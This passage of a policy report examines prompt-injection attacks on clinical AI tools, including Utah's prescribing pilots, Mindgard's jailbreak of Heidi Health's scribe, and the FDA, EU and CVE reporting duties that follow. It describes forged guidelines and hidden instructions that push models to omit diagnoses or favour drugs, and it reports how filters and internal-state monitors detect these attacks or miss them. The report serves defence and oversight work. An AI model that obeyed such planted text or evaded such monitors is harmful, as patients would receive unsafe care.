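The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension on 13 May. It warned that busy physicians may approve an AI's conclusions without much scrutiny, and said there was little independent evidence of safety in actual prescribing. It also asked for records showing what information the AI used and when clinicians overruled it. Those records would help in investigating an attack, although Public Citizen did not cite Mindgard's findings.

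In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, related specialists and medical students, urged the medical board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, a March analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found meaningful guardrails but limited evidence from before launch, and called for independent evaluation and public reporting of performance.

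### What the state asks of applicants

Utah's current application process is more demanding. The sixth of eight steps in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to provide a demonstration or test environment that the office can red-team. If the product uses generative AI, applicants must also list the test cases from their own red-teaming. For these products, the office prefers a test environment to a live demonstration because reviewers can work at their own pace and return to a feature that looks weak.

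The description of the process is undated. It lists members of relevant boards among the outside reviewers of a proposal, which fits a date after April 2026 because the medical board had complained that nobody consulted it about Doctronic. Even so, the office may have planned the red-teaming step before Mindgard published, and the description does not mention Mindgard or otherwise connect the two.

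| Subject | Doctronic agreement, October 2025 | Current application process |
|---|---|---|
| Attack testing by the state | No requirement | The applicant provides a product for the state to red-team |
| The company's own attack tests | No requirement | The applicant submits its test cases |
| Agreement with physicians | Monthly reports to the state | Also in public quarterly reports, with a human comparison |
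| Minimum attack resistance | None | None |

From the test cases, the state could see whether a company had tried forged labels, false medical notices and attempts to avoid referral, or had only asked its chatbot for obviously forbidden advice. The office asks for the desired outcome of each test, so its reviewers could run the same cases again and compare the results.

The order of the steps is less helpful because outside reviewers with clinical and technical expertise assess the full proposal at steps four and five, before the office receives the product to attack. A physician on that panel may therefore never learn that the product accepted a false dose. The office could fix this by sending the attack results to the reviewers before it signs the agreement.

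The process does not specify how many attacks the office should try or who should carry them out. It also does not require another round of attacks when the company changes its model, or before physicians stop reviewing every case. The public quarterly report must include at least the pilot's phase and its disagreement rate, but it does not have to include the results of attacks.

An applicant can also get through the first stage without considering attacks. The short-proposal rubric in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* covers evidence that the product works, benchmarks for moving between phases, and plans to monitor harm and return to an earlier phase if performance gets worse. It has no question about hostile inputs. Adding one would take little effort and would encourage companies to design for attacks before they had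 a finished product.

### Why agreement with physicians does not measure robustness

Utah set numerical thresholds in a later agreement with Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescriptions go out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. This allows at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second.

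These limits improve on the Doctronic agreement, which sets none. They could expose an AI that regularly misses side effects or misunderstands a dose, but they reveal very little about attacks because most or all of the requests will be honest.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile and the AI fails every time. The probability that the first 1,250 requests contain no attack at all is:

(1 − 1/10,000)¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 88%

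The AI would most likely reach the final phase without anyone testing its weakness. Even if the second group contained three successful attacks and the physicians noticed them all, the agreement rate would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. Legion could still pass with up to six other disagreements.

An attack may also deceive the physician. For example, a patient could manipulate the AI into leaving a serious side effect out of its summary. A reviewing physician who reads only the summary might then agree that the renewal looks safe, and the case would count as a success. Doctronic's other phase-one measures could record the same case as an approved request and a successful transmission to the pharmacy, so the attack could improve all three figures.

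Physicians can avoid this by reading the original conversation and comparing it with the pharmacy record. Doctronic's agreement requires logs of every decision point, and a company physician told MedCity News that he and his colleagues closely review the output of every patient interaction. But the physicians work for Doctronic, and a high agreement rate doesn't show whether they checked carefully or trusted the AI. One way to find out is to plant errors in some practice summaries and count how many the physicians catch.

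An attacker is more likely to go undetected in the final phase. If physicians review a random 10% of renewals and an attacker obtains ten improper ones, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is reviewed. With a 5% sample, the chance is 60%. The review also happens after the pharmacy has the prescription, so it can prevent a repeat but may come too late for the first patient.

Agreement rates are still worth publishing. Utah asks companies to compare them with how often two human reviewers agree, which makes them easier to interpret. A 98% agreement rate would be excellent if two physicians agreed on only 95% of the same cases, but less impressive if they agreed on 99.9%. Agreement rates don't show what the AI does when a patient sends it a forged label.

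For that, the state would need a separate attack test on a copy of the complete service, preferably before each reduction in physician review. The testers should focus on getting the AI to approve cases it should refer. The test would not require exposing any patient to an unsafe prescription.

### The October 2026 pilots and a draft law

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced a larger programme with outside evaluators that includes prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots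 by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

Outside evaluators could address the complaint that companies were judging their own products. They would be especially useful if they ran attacks as well as checking ordinary decisions, and if they could publish results a company disliked. Only recalculating the company's agreement rate would add some assurance about accuracy but almost none about robustness.

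The new pilots also allow AI to do more. Three could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI may write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

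When renewing a prescription, Doctronic can compare the requested drug and dose with what a clinician prescribed before, which is one of its best defences against manipulation. A patient starting treatment has no earlier prescription to compare, so the AI has to rely more on what the patient submits and on its own judgement. A fixed drug list and dose limits would still help, but the case for attack testing before physicians reduce their oversight is stronger for first prescriptions than for renewals.

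Utah is also considering permanent rules. On 24 November the AI office posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). It divides clinical AI into three classes:

- **Assistive systems** draft notes or suggest diagnoses, and a licensed provider must decide before any clinical action.
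- **Directive systems** act before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
- **Integrated autonomous systems** diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Approving a batch of renewals at a glance should not meet that definition, which would address part of Public Citizen's concern. Doctronic's first phase would probably count as assistive and its second as directive. The third might count as autonomous, since physicians would never see most of the renewals.

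The three classes depend on when a clinician reviews the AI's work. Neither the classes nor the FDA's two proposed risk axes measure how easily a patient or outsider could manipulate the AI. The legislature could require attack testing through the written protocol that every directive system must already have.

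## Where a prompt-injection finding is reported and what must follow

A researcher who manages to manipulate a clinical tool normally tells the maker first. The maker's duties then depend on whether the tool is a medical device, how dangerous the flaw is, and whether the flaw has injured anyone or exposed their data. If the flaw has done neither, a US maker can often fix it without telling a regulator. If the tool is not a medical device, there may be no obvious regulator to tell.

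### From discovery to publication

Section 524B requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to plan for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but the steps vary between companies. Heidi Health, an Australian company that makes an ambient scribe, has published fairly specific rules. Under Heidi Health's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) and the testing guidelines attached to it, the process runs roughly as follows:

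1. The researcher tests the product from their own account, without real patient data, and stops once they have confirmed the flaw.
2. They email the company the steps needed to reproduce it. For an AI flaw, they include the exact input, the model's response and the harm it could do in a clinic.
3. The company aims to confirm receipt and make a first assessment within 5 business days.
4. The two sides agree on a date for the fix, no more than 90 days after confirmed receipt unless both accept an extension.
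5. The company fixes the flaw and tells the researcher.
6. The researcher may publish, after giving the company a chance to review the text.

If the company doesn't respond within 5 business days, the researcher may publish after giving another 5 business days' written notice. Doctronic's support system twice closed Mindgard's ticket automatically, so a fallback like this is useful.

Heidi Health explicitly accepts reports of prompt injection and promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules. But it forbids automated or high-volume prompting meant to map how the system behaves. A researcher who gets one dangerous answer can't easily repeat the attack 300 times to learn how often it works, so the company has to measure that itself.

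### What the FDA expects once a device is on sale

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) measures risk by ease of exploitation and severity of harm, as does the agency's premarket advice. Its suggested scale for harm has five levels, from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death). The maker then classifies the risk as controlled, meaning acceptably low, or uncontrolled, and the FDA wants a definite choice even in borderline cases.

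If the risk is controlled, the maker can usually treat the fix as a routine update and need not report it separately. Makers of the highest-risk devices still describe such fixes in their annual reports.

If the risk is uncontrolled, a federal regulation on corrections and removals, 21 CFR part 806, requires a report to the FDA within 10 working days of starting the correction. The FDA does not intend to enforce that requirement if the maker meets four conditions:

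- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning about the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim safeguards and plans a fix.
- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, checks that the fix works and distributes it.
- It actively participates in an information sharing and analysis organisation, a group that exchanges warnings about threats, and gives the group its customer notices.

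The 30- and 60-day limits are therefore conditions for being exempt from reporting. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer releases an emergency patch within 60 days but must still report because it does not belong to an information-sharing group.

A separate regulation, 21 CFR part 803, covers adverse event reports. A maker generally has 30 calendar days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again.

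The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now issues federal cybersecurity advisories, which are public warnings about particular products. It can also pass a researcher's report to a product's maker. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers of the highest-risk devices to include a link to any advisory in their annual reports, but does not require them to request an advisory.

### One finding, no injured patient

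Suppose a company sells a decision support tool as a medical device in the United States and the EU. A researcher enters a fictional patient, adds a forged guideline, and gets the tool to recommend a drug contraindicated for that patient. The company learns of this on 1 March.

The possible harm is severe, so in the United States the classification depends mainly on how easily someone could plant the forged guideline and what would stop the prescription. The company might call the risk controlled because a doctor reviews every recommendation. That argument is weak if the doctor sees the same forged guideline, but much stronger if separate pharmacy software checks the drug against the patient's record and blocks it.

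If the company decides the risk is uncontrolled and wants to avoid a correction report, it has until 31 March to warn hospitals and offer an interim safeguard, such as turning off access to outside documents. It then has until 30 April to distribute a fix. The fix need not be a patch, because the FDA can accept another safeguard as a long-term solution if it makes the remaining risk acceptable.

| Duty | Does it apply? | Reason |
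|---|---|---|
| FDA correction report | Only if the risk is uncontrolled and the company misses one of the four conditions | The company makes the first judgement about risk |
| FDA adverse event report | Probably not | The drug injured nobody, though the FDA could see the answer as a malfunction likely to cause injury if repeated |
| US cybersecurity advisory | No | The company has no duty to seek one |
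| EU device incident report | Quite possibly | EU law includes incidents that might have led to serious harm |
| EU report of a safety correction | Yes, if the company changes tools in use to prevent a serious incident | The duty does not depend on an injury |
| EU AI Act incident report | No | The duty has not started for devices, and would not cover this case |
| Breach notification | No | The patient was fictional |

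If the tool qualifies for the US exemption for decision support software, the two FDA duties disappear.

### Device incidents and the AI Act in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident broadly enough to include near misses. A maker normally has 15 days to report one, 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. A maker that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. The company could argue that a researcher's test is not an incident because the tool never advised on a real patient, but withholding a report on that basis would be risky.

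The AI Act adds little here. The law firm Freshfields lists four outcomes that make an incident serious under the Act: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss doesn't count. For medical devices, *Article 73* limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights. An injection that made a tool deny treatment to patients of one ethnicity might qualify, while a death from a wrong dose would be reported through the medical-device system.

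COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Digital Omnibus has postponed the start of incident reporting for medical devices to August 2028. Draft guidance from the European Commission gives the original date, August 2026.

A hospital that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the maker immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation until the authorities have been told. A maker that wants to change a system prompt or filter quickly should therefore save a complete copy of the old version first.

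### When patient data is exposed

If the researcher's attack had revealed a real patient's record, notification duties could apply even if the tool's medical advice was correct. Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify the federal health department within the same period. The Federal Trade Commission has a similar rule for many health apps that HIPAA does not cover.

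In the EU, Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting* points out that this notice does not replace a report under the AI Act.

The GDPR also treats unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach. An attacker who used an AI scribe to add a false allergy to a real patient's record could trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline without reading or stealing anything. The same attack is harder to fit into HIPAA's definition, which covers improper acquisition, access, use or disclosure.

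### Why CVE numbers fit badly

After publication, a flaw may get a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that makers, hospitals and security companies know they are referring to the same flaw. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and many are makers that cover their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid these organisations to refuse a number just because the product uses AI. A flaw can get a number before anyone has a fix.

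It is hard to decide what counts as one prompt-injection flaw. The CVE Program recommends separate CVE numbers for flaws that can be fixed independently, but a maker may block one wording of an attack while another still works. The program's rules allow the second wording to count as a new flaw or as part of the old one. The program also advises against numbering every trick that gets past an inherently imperfect detector, and most prompt-injection filters fit that description.

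Makers' policies also differ. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and generally does not reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. But EchoLeak, a 2025 prompt-injection flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have exposed private data, received a CVE number. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A hospital that finds nothing about its chatbot in the CVE list therefore can't conclude that nobody has found a flaw.

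NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that all models are susceptible to hostile input, so assigning a CVE number to each model would not help anyone fix the problem. It makes a possible exception for deliberately poisoned models. The argument is reasonable for models, but a clinical tool is an application. If the tool gives a model unchecked documents and acts on the answer, its maker can change that design, and hospitals could use a CVE number to identify which versions to ask about. A working group of the CVE Program has drafted advice on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and according to minutes of the CVE Board, it also found that most problems arise in applications.

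### Severity scores and clinical harm

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker reaches the product, how complex the attack is, what access it needs and whether a user has to do something. The score also depends on the effects on confidentiality, integrity (whether information stays correct) and availability.

In CVSS version 3.1, attack complexity is either low or high. The score can't show that an attack works in 30% of attempts, or that it starts working after the supplier replaces the model. Scorers can also disagree. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish government record, lists EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical), while the security company Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* page lists it at 7.5 (high).

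CVSS also doesn't measure how badly a patient could be hurt. Suppose a simple attack over the internet can change a tool's advice without an account or any action by a user. If the scorer records a high loss of integrity and no other effect, and the damage stays within the product, the score is 7.5 whether the tool recommends a useless vitamin or thalidomide during pregnancy. If a doctor must first open the document containing the attack, the score in both cases falls to 6.5, which is only medium severity.

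The FDA's approach is better for clinical tools because it scores exploitability and rates patient harm separately. Heidi Health also combines CVSS with clinical impact, but its severity examples cover exposed records, hijacked accounts and ordinary software flaws. They don't include a dangerous clinical recommendation, so a researcher cannot tell how the company would rank one.

### A scribe with no obvious regulator

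In March 2026, Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* described getting Heidi's AI scribe, which is used in New Zealand's emergency departments, to offer diagnoses that its rules forbid. Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, replied that a user could do this only by deliberately manipulating their own session, that the test exposed no patient data, and that the company had already found and fixed the problem (Green, in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*).

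Heidi handled Mindgard's report far better than Doctronic did. By Mindgard's account, Heidi first replied on 19 February that it did not engage with unsolicited reports, but its security team asked for the details the same day. Mindgard sent them on 23 February and received access to a test system. On 1 March it confirmed that the fix stopped the attacks it had reported, though this retest doesn't show whether new attacks would fail. Mindgard published its findings on 18 March, and the first version of Heidi's disclosure policy is dated the same month.

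It is less clear who else should have received the report. A scribe that only drafts notes generally isn't a medical device in Australia, and a privacy regulator has little to investigate if no data leaked. Mindgard argues that a scribe is probably a device if it can be manipulated into giving a diagnosis. That argument goes too far, because device law depends heavily on the maker's intended purpose, and almost any scribe built on a general-purpose model could be made to give one.

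Health NZ, the buyer, endorsed the paid version of Heidi after privacy, security and expert reviews, according to its *Generative AI and Large Language Models*. Its director of digital innovation and AI, Sonny Taite, told Green that Mindgard had found a "minor issue" confined to a test session, and that the safeguards had worked as they should. His description of the issue is fair, but his claim about the safeguards is hard to reconcile with a scribe giving advice that its rules forbid.

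Australian regulators may take a larger role. Green cites Australian media reports that the Therapeutic Goods Administration was reviewing Heidi, and *Australian government warns doctors over AI scribing tools* (Pal, 2026) describes a wider review of AI scribes covering privacy, consent, data security and oversight. Heidi's disclosure policy sets no deadline for telling customers about a flaw. In the meantime, buyers could require one in their contracts, similar to the FDA's 30-day customer notice.

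### What the AI Incident Database records

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm and near misses involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, including about products that no device regulator covers. An entry does not necessarily mean that a patient was injured. One entry is a Korea JoongAng Daily story, *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), about the *JAMA Network Open* experiment, in which all the patients were simulated.

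The database can also preserve errors from news stories. The Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the manipulated answers persisted in more than 80% of cases for all three models, but in the study they persisted in 14 of 36 dialogues (39%) for Claude-3-haiku. If a patient took the wrong drug and nobody traced the error to an injection, the database would miss the case because there would be no story to submit.

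### Publication or secrecy

OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw private until it has a fix or a sufficient safeguard. With ordinary software, the case for secrecy weakens once customers have installed a patch. A published prompt injection can stay useful to attackers for longer, because a variation may get past the fix or work on another company's product. But companies could also use the lack of a complete fix as an excuse for permanent secrecy, so a firm limit such as Heidi's 90 days is sensible.

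A hospital needs to know the product and version, the kind of input that carried the attack, what the tool did, how often it failed and what to do until it is fixed. It can act on this without the exact wording of the attack, which is most useful to someone who wants to copy it. Researchers can share the wording privately with the maker and with testers who need to check the fix. Leaving it out of the public report won't stop a skilled attacker from working out something similar, but it makes casual copying harder.

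Mindgard's report on Heidi recommends adversarial testing before a national rollout, which is the kind of service Mindgard sells. The report also gives a lot of space to criminal advice that has little to do with clinical notes, although Mindgard expects misuse for diagnosis to be far more common. The recommendation is still sound, since the expert reviews in New Zealand apparently did not find the weakness.

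Welsh warned that exaggerated findings make companies less willing to work with researchers. That concern is fair, but companies also benefit from making flaws look small. Heidi asks to check researchers' write-ups for accuracy, and any payment is at its discretion and requires a signed release, so researchers hoping to be paid may soften their criticism. Hospitals can rely most on facts that both sides confirm. In Heidi's case, both confirm that the scribe broke its rules, that the reported attacks stopped working after the fix, and that the test exposed no patient data.

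## Limiting the harm when an injection succeeds

Hospitals have to plan for injections that succeed, because neither security agencies nor AI developers expect to prevent them all. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it can do, and warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

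The most dependable safeguards work outside the model. For example, software can reject an overdose no matter what the model writes. But these safeguards block only what their designers anticipated, and a manipulated recommendation can look normal.

### Training models to resist

Recent models resist hidden commands much better than the models in most of the medical studies. Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. For most other developers' models, the chance with 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%, and the lowest was 9.2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar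 to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injection, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Referral letters and retrieved guidelines are outside content, so the higher failure rate is the relevant one for many clinical tools.

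All these rates depend heavily on the attacker. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker from Gray Swan on 40 coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each, and 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded against the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic notes that the stronger attacker had practised on the test tasks, which a real one could rarely do. That objection is fair, but the 2.68% is no more reliable as a forecast.

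Gray Swan's attacks are designed to make an agent take an irreversible action, such as sending out private data, deleting files or moving money. A model could resist all of them and still accept a forged guideline that contains no command.

### Filters and marked text

Developers can filter a model's input and output, or mark outside text as untrusted. Microsoft calls its version of the second method "spotlighting", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

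Sakib and colleagues tried several published safeguards on MDAgents, one of the multi-agent systems that they attacked with planted passages:

| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Accuracy without attack, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.8% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Delimiters | Marks where the record starts and ends | 27.8% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| Written warning | Tells the model to ignore instructions in the record | 18.7% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
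| PromptGuard 2 | Flags a suspicious record, which then gets no answer | 18.7% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor | Finds and removes suspicious passages | 15.0% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Replaces Llama with a version trained to resist injection | Not applicable | 54.7% | 61.9% |

Marking the record did not help. The specially trained model lowered attack success by only 6 points, and it also lowered accuracy on untampered cases by almost 20 points. PromptArmor did best, but it flagged nothing in two other medical benchmarks, where the planted text uses persuasion instead of commands. David C also warns against filters that search for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a command in countless ways.

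If a filter such as PromptGuard 2 stops flagged records from getting an answer, someone can delay a patient's care by planting an obvious command in the patient's record. A hospital using such a filter would need to send flagged records to a person promptly.

Filters can also lower an attacker's success rate without stopping one who keeps trying. Anthropic's filter cut the stronger Gray Swan attacker's success against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks, compared with 38 without the filter.

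### Checking claims against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues built their own defence for planted text that reads like an ordinary clinical opinion. It copies the way doctors lay out their notes, which keep symptoms and test results apart from the doctor's assessment and plan. The defence starts after the system has reached a decision:

1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as an observation, such as a symptom or test result, or an interpretation, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction.
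2. A larger model checks whether any interpretation supports the decision or rules out an alternative. If none does, the decision stands.
3. If one does, the larger model judges every interpretation against the observations and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the decision.
4. The software deletes the interpretations that fail, and the original system decides again.

In the case of the newborn exposed to HIV, the defence deleted the forged expert consensus but kept a true statement that the mother's viral load put the baby at high risk. MDAgents then went back to recommending preventive zidovudine.

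The labels in the first step are essential. When the researchers removed that step, a planted claim could serve as evidence for itself, and the expert-consensus note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

The full defence cut attack success against MDAgents to 3.7% with Qwen and 7.4% with Llama, far below any result in the table. Accuracy on unattacked cases changed by less than a percentage point. With MedGemma-27B, a medical model, attack success against MDAgents fell from 53.7% to 6.0% on a set of 100 questions. The defence was less effective on the free-text answers in MPIB, the medical injection benchmark, where the share of at least moderately harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%.

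Attackers who knew about the defence and targeted one of its steps succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. An attacker who could rewrite the passage up to five times after seeing the system's answers succeeded in 27% to 35%, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. This is a large improvement, but a patient or outsider who can keep trying would still succeed about three times in ten. Sakib and colleagues expect that attackers who can optimise their text against the defence's own models may do better.

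The defence doesn't check observations. If someone changes a potassium result, every later step will use the false number, so the hospital has to protect laboratory data at its source. The tests used examination questions and other benchmarks rather than real patients' records.

More troublingly, the defence deletes some true advice. Adding a correct expert note to each MedQA question raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence running. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut it back to 52%. The checking model tends to reject what it cannot confirm, so most of the loss falls on questions it can't answer itself, where a specialist's letter is most useful. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checker access to trusted clinical sources, which could help if an attacker cannot alter them.

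The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records, so price is unlikely to stop hospitals from using it. A hospital could show the doctor each deleted sentence, so that a real specialist's opinion isn't removed without the doctor knowing.

### Reading the model's internal state

A manipulated answer may contain no sign of the attack. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, therefore looked for signs inside the model. A model represents each token it processes as thousands of numbers. The researchers used a second model, the verbaliser, to turn these numbers into short English descriptions. A third model, the judge, checked the descriptions for signs of an injection. The judge did not receive the original document, so the planted instruction could not reach it directly. For comparison, the judge also checked the first model's ordinary answers.

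The main tests used 50 real, de-identified discharge summaries and 19 medical images. In one attack, the researchers instructed the model, Gemma-3-27B, to leave illnesses out of its summary. In the other, they instructed it to favour two particular drugs, including nifedipine, when recommending treatment for high blood pressure. They disguised each instruction as either a hospital style guide or a message from the system.

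| Attack | Disguise | Input | Flagged from internal state | Flagged from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit illnesses | Style guide | Text | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Omit illnesses | System message | Text | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Omit illnesses | Style guide | Image | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Omit illnesses | System message | Image | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Favour drugs | Style guide | Text | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
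| Favour drugs | System message | Text | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Favour drugs | Style guide | Image | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Favour drugs | System message | Image | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

The monitor was best at detecting omissions, which are the hardest manipulations to notice in an answer. In one case, the summary of an untouched record named a kidney cancer. After the attack, the summary contained only general reassurance, but the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned keeping the language positive and reporting no further concerns.

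The monitor did worst against the most effective attack. With the false system message in text, Gemma recommended nifedipine in all 50 cases, and the monitor flagged 7. When the researchers repeated the text tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor again caught nearly all the omissions (99 of 100) but only 17 of 50 drug attacks disguised as a style guide. It flagged 6 of 50 drug attacks disguised as a system message and 6 of 50 clean cases, so its flags did not help distinguish that attack from clean cases.

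Those 6 false alarms amount to 12%, too many for routine use. On Gemma, there was at most 1 false alarm in any group of clean cases. But with only 50 cases, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of around 10%. The researchers also gave the judge descriptions of the attack categories they were studying, and did not test attacks designed to evade the monitor.

In a smaller experiment, Hauke and colleagues gave Gemma 20 plainly unsafe clinical requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 harmless ones. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with the other 6. While it was still reading the requests, signs of concern appeared in its internal state for 11 of the 14 it refused and all 6 it carried out, but for none of the harmless ones. The researchers suggest, only as an idea for future work, that a monitor might use such signs to hold an answer before it reaches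 the patient.

The method is slow because it requires a second pass through the model and a written description of every token. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a hospital renting a commercial model normally doesn't have, so the developer would have to run the monitor. A simple classifier trained on the same kind of numbers takes less computation. Hauke and colleagues cite one, PIShield, that missed 1.4% of injections on average and raised false alarms on 0.5% of clean inputs. But a new type of attack would require new training data, and the classifier gives clinicians a score with no explanation.

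### Limiting what the tool can do

If a tool has no permission to change a prescription, an injection cannot make it do so. David C recommends relying on fixed limits like this, enforced by ordinary software, rather than on keeping hostile text away from the model. He endorses the rule that when a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An outside clinic cannot enter orders at the hospital, so an agent reading that clinic's letter shouldn't be able to either.

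Microsoft's FIDES uses a related idea called information flow control. Software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that untrusted information should not influence. PYMNTS describes it as a deterministic way to prevent indirect injection, meaning that the block doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The approach suits actions that a letter should never cause, such as opening another patient's record, but it helps less when the letter is supposed to affect the outcome. For example, the hypothetical referral assistant has to use the symptoms in a letter to rank the patient, and no permission rule can establish whether those symptoms are true.

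Anthropic combines its injection filter with a classifier that reviews an agent's actions before they happen. In 110 browser tasks with ten attempts each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without these safeguards and never with them. However, red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the safeguards, so the result is encouraging only about known attacks. A classifier can also make mistakes that a fixed ban cannot, so a clinical agent should have both a classifier and fixed bans.

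### Checks against independent databases

Pharmacy software can check a recommendation against normal dose ranges, known drug interactions and the patient's allergies. This check should stop a tenfold overdose even if a forged guideline misled both the model and the doctor. It could also block a thalidomide prescription for a patient whose record shows she is pregnant.

The check would not protect the newborn with HIV exposure, because the harmful advice was to give no drug. It might also accept a normal dose of an unnecessary medicine. A database is only independent if the attacker can't change what it contains. If a manipulated scribe deletes a penicillin allergy from the patient's record and the pharmacy software reads that same record, the check won't flag a prescription for penicillin.

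There is little direct evidence on how many injections these checks would stop. The *JAMA Network Open* study, MPIB, and Sakib and colleagues' experiments all measured the model's answer without passing it through pharmacy software. Hospitals could cheaply measure how many the checks catch by sending the bad recommendations from such studies to a test copy of their own system.

### Human review

Doctors can catch errors that no rule covers, but they need something to compare the answer with. Hauke and colleagues asked two physicians, a resident and a specialist, to look for signs of manipulation in 234 of Gemma's answers. The physicians flagged almost none of the summaries from which the attack had removed illnesses. They flagged far more of the answers affected by drug attacks hidden in images, on average 87% for one disguise and 74% for the other. Many of those answers cited an institutional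 prescribing note, which revealed the manipulation.

The two physicians saw only the answers, not the discharge summaries or images behind them. Their results show that reading only the summary before approving it offers almost no protection against omissions. The study didn't test how often a doctor with the full record open would notice a cancer missing from the summary, and two physicians are too few to estimate a general detection rate.

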